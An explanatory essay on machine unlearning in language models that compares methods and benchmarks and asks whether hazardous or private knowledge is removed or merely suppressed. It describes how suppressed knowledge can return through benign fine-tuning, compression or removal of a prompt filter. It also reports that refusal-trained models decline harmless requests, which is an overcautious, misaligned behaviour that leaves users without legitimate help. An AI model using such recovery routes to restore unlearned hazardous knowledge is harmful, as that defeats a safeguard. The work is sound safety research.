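# Collateral forgetting and relearning after machine unlearning: is the knowledge removed or suppressed?

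## What unlearning methods do, and what removal would mean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or facts, without retraining it from the start. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn personal details, copyrighted prose and dangerous technical knowledge from their training text. Unlearning often has two side effects. Harmless knowledge closely related to the target also gets worse (collateral forgetting), and later training often brings the target back (relearning), sometimes even when the new training text is harmless and does not contain the answers (benign relearning).

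Both side effects bear on whether unlearning removes knowledge or suppresses it. Knowledge has been removed if nobody could recover it from the model any more, and suppressed if it is still in the model but no longer produced under ordinary questioning. A quiz cannot settle which has happened, because the model can respond the same way in both cases.

### Why nobody can simply delete a fact

A language model is a calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training uses real text and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss measures how improbable the model made that token, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set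 of text after the main training, called pretraining.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, while it processes a particular text. They are gone when the processing ends, but the weights persist, so any fact that a model keeps between conversations is stored in the weights.

No particular weight in a model holds the knowledge to be removed. The central contrast in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is that an administrator can find and erase a record in a database, but nobody can cleanly locate one training example in a model's parameters and cut it out.

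People still want to remove knowledge from models, for several reasons. Privacy came first. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still in dispute. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed unlearning as a low-compute remedy, applied after training, for language models that had memorised private text. The second reason is copyright. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK*, cite the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The third is dangerous knowledge, above all in biology and computer security. Developers usually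 train models to refuse harmful requests. Users keep finding prompts that get round the refusal, but no prompt could extract knowledge that the model no longer had.

Whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed matters more when people outside the company have the weights. Good suppression may be enough if a company keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets customers ask the model questions. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so suppression is only as useful as it is hard to undo. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but this second standard seems too lenient for published weights.

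The only dependable way to get a model that has not learned something is to remove the relevant data from the training set and train a new model on the rest. The removed data are called the forget set, the data on which performance should be preserved are the retain set, and the new model is the retrained reference. Nearly all definitions of unlearning rely on this reference. Ren and colleagues, for example, define the task as finding a model whose output distribution is as close as possible to that of the retrained reference. The field exists because retraining costs too much to repeat for every deletion request.

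The retrained model is a clean standard only where somebody knows exactly which texts carry the fact, because retraining works by leaving out documents. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can exclude a specific paper on designing viruses, but a general grasp of how to make a toxic molecule is a pattern spread over many texts, and no list of documents corresponds to it. A model may also infer a fact that none of its training texts state.

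### Four methods and their losses

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example, which for a question x with answer y is −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. Gradient ascent flips the sign and trains on the forget set only. In other words, it minimises

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y|x)

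and so drives the probability of the recorded answers down. The thought behind it is that training on the forget set went downhill, so climbing back up should roughly retrace the path. Jang and colleagues reported that a few such steps made models forget target passages with little or no harm to the larger models' general ability.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the loss keeps improving as the answer becomes less likely, even when it is already very unlikely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simple classifier that the push from an already forgotten example does not fade, so the weights keep moving away from the starting model at a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The model's usefulness quickly falls to zero, the forgetting looks good for a brief period and then also deteriorates,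 and the output turns to gibberish. Anyone using the method has to stop during that brief period, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would show when to do so.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. While it raises the loss on the forget set it lowers the loss on the retain set:

L_GD = −(loss on the forget set) + α · (loss on the retain set)

Here α sets the weight of the retain set, and when α is zero the method is plain gradient ascent again. A common variant instead trains the model to keep its next-token probabilities on the retain set close to those it had before unlearning. Both versions directly protect only the text in the retain set. Other knowledge is safe only if it happens to depend on the same weights in the same way, which suggests one source of collateral forgetting.

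NPO, or negative preference optimization, keeps the direction of gradient ascent and changes the force. Zhang and colleagues started from a standard way of training chatbots on pairs of responses, one that human judges preferred and one that they rejected. They dropped the preferred half and treated each forget-set answer as a rejected response. Write r for the probability that the current model gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is then

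L_NPO = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a positive constant. Since rᵝ cannot fall below zero, neither can the loss. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied, example by example, by the weight 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1, so the two methods begin with the same step. Suppose the answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was. With β = 1 the weight has dropped to about 0.02, and the example hardly pulls any more. With β = 0.1 it is still about 0.77, and as β goes to zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift away linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and only logarithmically under NPO.

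They also found, on a benchmark described below, that NPO with a retain term gives fluent wrong answers in the style of the right ones. A model never trained on the facts would respond in roughly the same way, rather than with gibberish.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it for hazardous knowledge, where a developer has sample texts from a field but no list of the exact facts to go. The method begins with a frozen copy of the original model and a choice of one layer. It then draws a random direction, a vector u of length one, and keeps it fixed throughout. Write h(t) for the activations of the model under training at token t in that layer, and h₀(t) for those of the frozen copy. There are two terms:

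L_forget = average over tokens of hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens of ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The total loss is L_forget + α·L_retain. The forget term pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same point, c·u, where c is a large constant and u is a random direction unrelated to the subject matter. Li and colleagues found that large activations of this kind are hard for the later layers to process. The retain term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

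For hazardous text, Li and colleagues used biology papers from the PubMed database and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. They had prepared harmless text from the same two fields to use as ordinary text, but chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better with less similar text. Text too close to the target tended to teach the unlearned material back. Benign relearning was therefore already a problem during unlearning, and using Wikitext to avoid it left neighbouring biology without explicit protection.

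RMU also updates the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, so the later layers keep their pretrained weights. Li and colleagues concede that for this reason RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". As evidence against this, they report that simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking out the right answers, and that an automated search for adversarial prompts failed on two test questions. They set aside later fine-tuning because a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning last.

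Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO aim to remove knowledge, while RMU aims to suppress it. This classification is a useful reminder that the methods differ, but a method meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it. RMU has remained a standard point of comparison, including in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

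### How the benchmarks keep score

The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing a test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about precursors to that knowledge, topics close to it, or components of it. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter, from A to D, to which it assigns the highest score.

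Random guessing scores 25%, and unlearning researchers aim for that score. *TULIP* (2026) still uses it as the standard for success. RMU lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions.

Such scores include points a model would get by guessing, which must be subtracted before the scores can indicate how much it knows. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It!*, subtract 25 points from the scores before and after unlearning, then divide the later score by the earlier one. In their run, RMU reduced a small Google model's score on the biology questions from 58.6% to 31.5%. The model therefore kept more than half of its raw score, but only 19% of its score above chance.

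The proper target is whatever the retrained reference would score, which may be above chance. A model that had never read any virology might still rule out implausible options from general knowledge or from the wording. A score of 31.2% therefore does not necessarily mean that hazardous knowledge remains, even though it is too high to be explained by lucky guessing. With 1,273 biology questions, luck would move a guesser's score by only about a point. For WMDP, we cannot determine the reference's score from the benchmark alone.

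Researchers use MMLU to check what else unlearning damages. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. They scored answers in the same way, by the most probable letter, and random guessing again gives 25%. Researchers often report the average over all subjects, which barely changes if accuracy collapses in two of them. With RMU, the subjects that suffer are those closest to the target, so the average can hide the damage.

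*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem of the missing reference by using invented facts. GPT-4 made up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, so these authors do not appear in any model's pretraining data. An experimenter first fine-tunes a pretrained model on all 4,000 pairs, then applies an unlearning method to erase 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The experimenter also fine-tunes a second copy of the same pretrained model on only the remaining authors. This copy can serve as the retrained reference because it was never trained on the forgotten authors, and producing it takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining.

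The score for forgetting takes a few steps. For each question about a forgotten author, the examiner has a reworded version of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. "Her primary genre is historical fiction" might stand against "her primary genre is romance". The truth ratio is

(average likelihood of the wrong answers) ÷ (likelihood of the reworded right answer)

with each likelihood adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that has learned the fact gives a low ratio. The examiner collects the ratios over the whole forget set for the unlearned model and for the reference, and compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the widest gap between two cumulative curves. The p-value of the test is the forget quality. Researchers commonly take a value above 0.05 to mean that the test cannot tell the two models apart. For a model that had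 undergone no unlearning, with 10% of the authors as the forget set, Maini and colleagues got about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

A second number, model utility, combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the authors to be kept, real authors, and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very bad result pulls it down sharply. None of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, made the model forget well while keeping its utility intact. NPO with a retain term was the first method to do so at 10%.

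TOFU is valuable because the right answer is known, and researchers were still using it in autumn 2026, as in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026). But a high p-value is weak evidence that the two models match. It means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is more likely with the 40 questions of the smallest forget set than with the 400 of the largest. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also reports that forget quality depends heavily on which wording of the right answer is used. And the test compares the models only before any further fine-tuning.

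### Removal as zero information

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal in a way that does not depend on any particular quiz. Its example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, the correct year, or 1949. The definition compares our world with a hypothetical one in which the year is 1949 and the training text is otherwise the same. Developers in both worlds train a model and then apply the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, the two sets of weights will differ only by the chance involved in training, and nobody could tell from the weights which world they came from.

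In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both dates are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. After removal, a full inspection of the weights leaves it at one bit. If the weights settle the matter, the mutual information is one bit, and the fact is still there, whatever the model says when someone asks.

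This standard is demanding because a fact counts as present if any possible method could recover it from the weights, however much compute that takes.

Methods that push an answer down can leave the knowledge in the weights. Suppose the correct date is 1948, and gradient ascent makes "1948" far less likely than "1949". The model now gives the wrong date every time, which would look like forgetting on a quiz. But anyone who knows how the developer treated the model can infer the right date from the wrong one, because if 1949 were correct, the same treatment would have made the model answer "1948". The full bit of information that distinguishes the two dates is still in the weights. Similarly, a score far below 25% on a four-choice test is a sign of knowledge, because guessing would score about 25%.

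However, the mutual-information definition doesn't require preserving anything else in the model. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers would reduce the mutual information to zero but make the model useless. Matching the retrained reference is stricter in this respect because it requires preserving the rest of what the model learned. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, state this requirement formally. For any set of possible weights, unlearning and retraining should produce weights in that set with nearly equal probability. Some methods come with a proof that they meet this requirement, but the four above do not.

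Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to facts that nobody could guess. A model can use general knowledge to rule out that an organisation is a million years old, even if its weights hold no trace of the organisation's actual age. The restriction causes few problems for facts such as years and birthdays. It suits hazardous knowledge less well, because much of that knowledge consists of skills and of conclusions that a capable reader could derive.

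Researchers can't compute the mutual information directly, because that would require many training runs on data from worlds in which the facts differ. They try to extract the answer instead, for example by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others, as Deeb and Roger do. If an extraction succeeds and the attacker did not supply the answer, the information was in the weights, but a failed extraction doesn't show that the information was absent, because a different method might still recover it.

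### What each account predicts

The table shows what we should expect to observe if unlearning removed the knowledge and if it only suppressed it. The last kind of observation involves compression, which developers use to make models smaller and cheaper to run. They may store each weight with fewer digits (quantization) or set many weights to zero (pruning).

| Observation | If the knowledge is removed | If the knowledge is suppressed | Where the predictions coincide |
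|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to related knowledge | None beyond what the retrained reference shows, if the removal is precise. A crude method destroys neighbouring knowledge for good. | None if the block is narrow. A broad block also silences neighbouring knowledge, which stays in the weights. | Both allow any amount of damage. Only its reversibility separates them. |
| Recovery after fine-tuning on data without the answers | No more than the retrained reference gains from the same data. | Forgotten answers can return, often after little training. | Both fit a result of no recovery. |
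| Comparison with a model that never learned the material | The two match on the forgotten facts, before and after further training. | The two may match at first and then part when both undergo the same training. | Both fit a match on ordinary questions. |
| Answer probabilities | The right answer is no more and no less likely than equally plausible wrong ones. | The right answer may stay more likely than the wrong ones even when the model does not give it, or become oddly unlikely. | Both fit probabilities at the level of guessing. |
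| Compression | The forgotten answers stay away. | The answers can return if rounding or pruning disturbs the block. | Both fit a result of no return. |

The first row is the most likely to mislead, because the amount of collateral damage doesn't show whether a method removed knowledge or suppressed it. Scrambling activations can stop a model from answering questions on a whole subject without erasing any of it, while a precise removal would leave neighbouring knowledge intact. It would help to test whether the damaged knowledge returns when the target knowledge does. If training on harmless text that contains neither restores both, the same suppression was probably blocking both.

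Removal and suppression predict different results when a model is fine-tuned on data that doesn't contain the answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that a perfectly unlearned model should not recover the forgotten content when fine-tuned on benign data, and neither should a model retrained without that content. Comparing the two makes the test fair, because fine-tuning may teach a model the format of the questions or how to guess better, which would also help a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger raise a related objection to experiments that count how many training steps a model needs to relearn the forgotten material itself. Without a baseline, nobody knows how many steps would show that the knowledge was gone, and some methods simply make fine-tuning slower.

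The compression row assumes that suppression is a small change laid over intact knowledge. Zhang, Xia and colleagues call such forgetting shallow, meaning that the knowledge is missing at the model's current weights but available at weights close by. Compression moves the weights a short way without using any new text, so it may undo the suppression. But it may also move them in a direction that leaves the suppression in place, or damage the knowledge as well.

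In every row of the last column, a failure to recover the knowledge is consistent with both removal and suppression. Recovery can show that a method suppressed the knowledge, but the case for removal can only build up as repeated extraction attempts fail. The answer may also differ between facts, because mutual information comes in degrees. One unlearning run may erase some items in the forget set, hide others, and leave a third group partly recoverable.

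## How much related knowledge is lost on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks

The 2024 experiments that introduced RMU produced some of the earliest measurements of collateral forgetting. Li and colleagues used the method on three open models, unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, and then tested them on WMDP and MMLU. They left out chemistry because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

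| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
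| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

RMU lowered each model's average MMLU accuracy by only one or two points. In an online summary, Li and colleagues described MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched" by an earlier version of the method. But accuracy in virology fell by 26.5 points on Zephyr and 34.9 on Yi, to about the level of guessing on both, and accuracy in computer security fell by 20 to 38 points. It fell by at most six points in college biology and college computer science, which are broader and further from the targeted knowledge.

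If each of the 57 subjects counts equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point fall in virology lowers the average by less than half a point (26.5 ÷ 57), and its fall in computer security lowers it by about another third of a point. Even a subject that dropped from a perfect score to guessing would lower the average by only 1.3 points. If every question counted equally instead, the two falls would lower the average even less, because both subjects have fewer questions than most.

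Scores are also noisy in subjects with few questions. Computer security and college computer science have 100 test questions each, so Mixtral's apparent three-point gain in computer science amounts to three questions. Noise of that size cannot explain the drops in virology and computer security, which appear in all three models.

WMDP's chemistry questions are about as hazardous as its biology questions, yet accuracy on them barely changed for two of the models and fell by about three points for the third. RMU evidently made the models worse at the subjects of the texts it trained on and at closely related subjects, rather than at dangerous material in general.

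Older methods reduced hazardous knowledge less and did more collateral damage. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, left most of the target knowledge accessible. It lowered Zephyr's score on the WMDP biology questions by only 4.2 points, but cut its MMLU virology score by 15 points and its overall MMLU average by 13.4.

### Unlearning ordinary school subjects

It is debatable whether a loss in virology counts as collateral damage when the target is dangerous biology. Li and colleagues also ran a test with harmless subjects, deciding in advance what the model should forget and what it should keep. They took three groups of MMLU subjects that seemed fairly separate from the rest of the benchmark, collected textbooks on each, and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with the textbook passages as the forget set. For each group, they then tested the model on a closely related subject it was supposed to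 keep.

| Subjects to unlearn | Score on them | Related subject to keep | Score on it | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (high-school micro and macro) | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| Law (international and professional) | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Physics (high-school, conceptual and college) | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics (high-school and college) | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |

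The model's jurisprudence score fell 34 points, more than its scores on the law subjects that RMU was supposed to remove. The jurisprudence score had started higher, and it kept about a quarter of its lead over chance, compared with less than a tenth for the law subjects. Even so, the model would have been close to useless for discussing legal theory.

Econometrics lost much less, about a fifth of its score above chance. One likely reason is that econometrics questions are largely statistics, which a school economics textbook barely covers, whereas jurisprudence shares most of its vocabulary and many of its ideas with the rest of law. Subjects that seem equally close to the unlearned material may overlap with it to quite different degrees in the model.

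Zephyr's mathematics score fell by 5.4 points, more than half of its original 9.6-point margin above guessing. Li and colleagues describe the fall as a small variation, and part of it could be noise, because the test has only a few hundred questions. But a small fall in points does not show that little knowledge was affected, because a score that starts this close to guessing cannot fall much.

The averages in the last column include the subjects targeted for unlearning, so part of each drop is intended.

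### How far the damage spreads

These experiments compare a target with one or two hand-picked neighbours. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) mapped the spread of damage more systematically. They sorted Wikipedia passages by meaning into ten well-separated domains and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately and measured the damage on the forget set, on other passages from the same domain, and on passages from the other nine domains. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten.

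They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. They divided each passage's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. For Llama under gradient ascent, the average ratios were 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 in the same domain and 2.42 in the other domains. The same order held on average for both models and all three methods.

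The logarithm of this ratio is the rise in loss, so the three figures correspond to rises of roughly 1.6, 1.3 and 0.9. Loss on text from unrelated domains therefore rose more than half as much as loss on the forget set. This is an extreme case, because this version of gradient ascent had no retain term to preserve performance on other text. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, with average ratios between 1.05 and 1.65 even on the forget set. The amount of damage depended mostly on the method, and how it was spread across the texts depended on their distance from the forget set.

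Perplexity can rise without any loss of knowledge if the model has become worse at predicting ordinary prose. Su and colleagues therefore wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested Llama on them after gradient ascent, without showing it the text. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 points in the same domain and 2.9 points in other domains.

The order is the same, but the pattern is weaker than in the perplexities. The gap between the same domain and distant ones is less than a point, so the answers in this run are better evidence that damage spreads widely than that it fades with distance. Gradient ascent multiplied the perplexity of the forget-set passages by about five, but the model still answered 52.1% of the questions about them correctly, down from 61.4%.

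Some forget sets also did harm far outside their own domain, and some domains suffered more than others whatever the target was. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict, before any unlearning took place, how much of the damage would leak from the forget set to another set of texts. The models used features such as the two sets' distance in meaning, relative lengths and shared vocabulary. For Llama under gradient ascent, the best predictor accounted for 71% of the variation in a domain it had not seen. Features comparing the two sets were more useful than features of either set alone.

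Distance in meaning between texts is only a stand-in for how similarly the model represents them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) measured that similarity by comparing the activations a model produces for each retained example with those for the forget set. It also checked how far the model's answer to each retained example had drifted from the original after unlearning. The closer an example was to the forget set, the more its answer deteriorated. The next section discusses how the geometry of the network might explain this.

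Xu and colleagues worked mainly with RWKU, a benchmark in which the targets are real public figures and the questions to keep include facts about their close associates and related topics. It scores an answer by how much of the correct wording it contains. The results make the weakness of MMLU as a safety check very plain:

| Llama3-8B after | Questions about the targets | Questions about neighbours | MMLU |
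|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE, trained with the PPO algorithm | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |

RULE uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is rewarded for the desired ones. It lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge by 26 points but left the MMLU score unchanged. Gradient ascent lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge almost as much as the score on the target knowledge, while the MMLU score rose slightly.

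Xu and colleagues applied the proximity result to their own method by training more often on the nearest retained examples than on distant ones. With PPO, this raised the neighbour score from 61.6 to 67.7 and left forgetting about the same. The gain supports the idea that the nearest examples most need protection, though the score was still about 20 points below the original model's.

### Topics with both harmful and harmless uses

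Dangerous knowledge is often knowledge people need for legitimate work. A security engineer, for example, has to understand attacks to stop them. Dividing the data by subject does not give a sensible target for unlearning such dual-use topics, because the same subject contains both harmful and harmless material.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark for this problem with 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 topics such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. One text in each pair puts the topic to harmful use and the other to harmless use. They fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful one. For two of the models, they also fine-tuned a separate copy on the harmless half alone. This copy serves as the retrained reference, but it leaves out the harmful texts only from fine-tuning and keeps whatever the model learned in pretraining.

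A second language model graded the responses for harmfulness and for helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the two measures how well a model separates the uses of a topic. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
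| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent reduced harmfulness almost to the reference's level but also removed most of the helpfulness. RMU did best of the four unlearning methods but reached only half the reference's score. The shortfall in helpfulness here, 0.52 against 0.67, is collateral forgetting in the strict sense, because a model that had never seen the harmful half did better.

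Across three Qwen models, from 3 to 32 billion weights, RMU's difference improved with model size, from 0.26 to 0.53, while SimNPO's stopped improving at 7 billion. Kale and Harris also found that how well a topic separated depended more on the topic and the model than on the method. Automation was among the best-separated topics on the smallest Qwen model for three of the four methods, but among the worst on Llama for all four. A developer would therefore struggle to predict from one model which harmless uses another would lose.

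Kale and Harris acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model might tell them apart by style. They left out the most dangerous topics. They also did not tune the methods to the task, and better settings might narrow the gap.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a method designed to preserve related knowledge. It first records the activations a model uses for harmless questions in the same field, then allows only weight changes that barely alter those activations' effects. On Qwen3.5-4B, one version cut the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the matching harmless questions. On Gemma-3-4B, the same version reduced the compliance rate only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

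The second version, which edits the weights in a single step, kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the harmless questions. But it lowered Gemma's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%, and that of another model, Granite, from 38.4% to 31.5%. These small drops make the high accuracy less impressive, because a method that left the model unchanged would also cause no collateral damage. Any measure of collateral damage therefore has to be read alongside the amount of forgetting.

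### What a lower score can mean

Some loss of knowledge related to the target may be desirable. WMDP's biology questions include 228 on dual-use virology and 228 on viral vectors, and Li and colleagues count expert-level virology among the things to remove. A model that had never been trained on the papers in their forget set would probably know less virology too. Li and colleagues still treat the loss of introductory virology and computer security as a sign that RMU removes too much, and they had planned to keep general knowledge of both fields.

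A developer might accept more loss of related knowledge in biology than in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues argue that some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful to attackers, while most cybersecurity knowledge also helps defenders. They suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved researchers use the original. That would limit the harm from collateral forgetting without making the unlearning more precise.

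WMDP has no reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten, so nobody can say how many of the 26.5 points that Zephyr lost in virology were excessive. The same is true of the loss in jurisprudence, since a model that had read no law textbooks would presumably also be worse at legal theory. But it would be surprising if its score above chance were three quarters lower.

A score can also fall because the model has trouble with the test. The model has to read the options, work out which one is right and match it to its letter. The inflated activations that RMU produces may disrupt any of these steps. When Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with adversarial prompts, it produced strings of stray letters and punctuation. A model in this state would score about 25% on virology whether or not it still held the facts. Later experiments partly avoid this problem by measuring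 the probabilities of full answers instead of letters.

The failure can't be a general loss of the ability to handle the question format, because the same models still answered college biology questions in that format. It occurs only on certain subjects, which is what we would expect either if the facts about those subjects were gone or if recognising the topic triggered a block.

Open-ended tests have a similar problem with refusals. RULE first trains the model to decline questions about the targets. If the model then declines a question about one of their associates, it scores low on RWKU even though it may know the answer. In ConceptGuard, the model with refusal training was less helpful than the reference (0.48 against 0.67). Kale and Harris attribute this partly to the model refusing harmless requests.

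The size of the collateral loss has little to do with whether knowledge was removed. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instructed models not to answer questions in the target fields correctly. On Yi-34B, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 76.2% to 43.0% and the MMLU average from 72.8% to 61.0%. The MMLU drop was larger than the one RMU caused on the same model, even though the prompt left the weights unchanged and all of the knowledge in place.

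Their own method, by contrast, lowered scores on the target subjects and spared the related ones. It places a small classifier in front of the model to detect questions about the target, and adds noise to the numerical form of those questions before the model processes them. Zephyr's scores fell to 20.6% in economics, 24.5% in law and 23.1% in physics. Its scores in econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics fell by less than a tenth of a point, if at all. These results are ideal by the usual standards for unlearning, since the target subjects are at or below chance and the related subjects are intact, but anyone with the weights could remove the filter and recover the original model.

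Scores on the target don't prove removal either, and a score far below chance is a sign that knowledge remains. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a score, 14.2% on the economics questions, and presents it as the strongest forgetting among the methods compared.

The subject scores do show that RMU and the other methods that change weights rarely affect only the target. The filter, a small classifier that sees only the question, could separate law from jurisprudence without lowering the model's jurisprudence score, so the wording of the questions is enough to tell the two subjects apart. RMU's trouble separating them must therefore come from how it changes the network.

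## Why the damage falls on neighbouring knowledge

A neural network turns each input into activations, and its later weights process similar activations in similar ways. Inputs about law and jurisprudence produce similar activations, so a change that alters the output for one tends to alter it for the other. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out what this implies in models simple enough for exact calculation, then tested the prediction on image classifiers.

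They measure collateral forgetting on each example as the gap between the unlearned model's prediction and that of the retrained reference model. Any loss that the reference model also shows does not count, because it is a proper consequence of deleting the data.

### Gradient ascent on one example

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. Write x for the list of features and θ for the weights. The prediction is then the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The error is the prediction minus the true answer, and the loss is the square of the error. To forget a single example x_f, gradient ascent with step size η repeats the update

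θ ← θ + 2η · (error on x_f) · x_f

Each ascent step moves the weights only along x_f and multiplies the error on x_f by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖². It also shifts the prediction for any other example x_q by 2η · (error on x_f) · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩. If that inner product is zero, the prediction for x_q does not change, however long the ascent continues.

Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected loss on a retained example exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

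⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers, and c depends on the step size, the number of steps and the length of x_f, but not on x_q. The inner product appears squared because the loss squares the shift in the prediction. The approximation improves as the training set grows, because leaving out one example from a large set hardly changes the retrained model.

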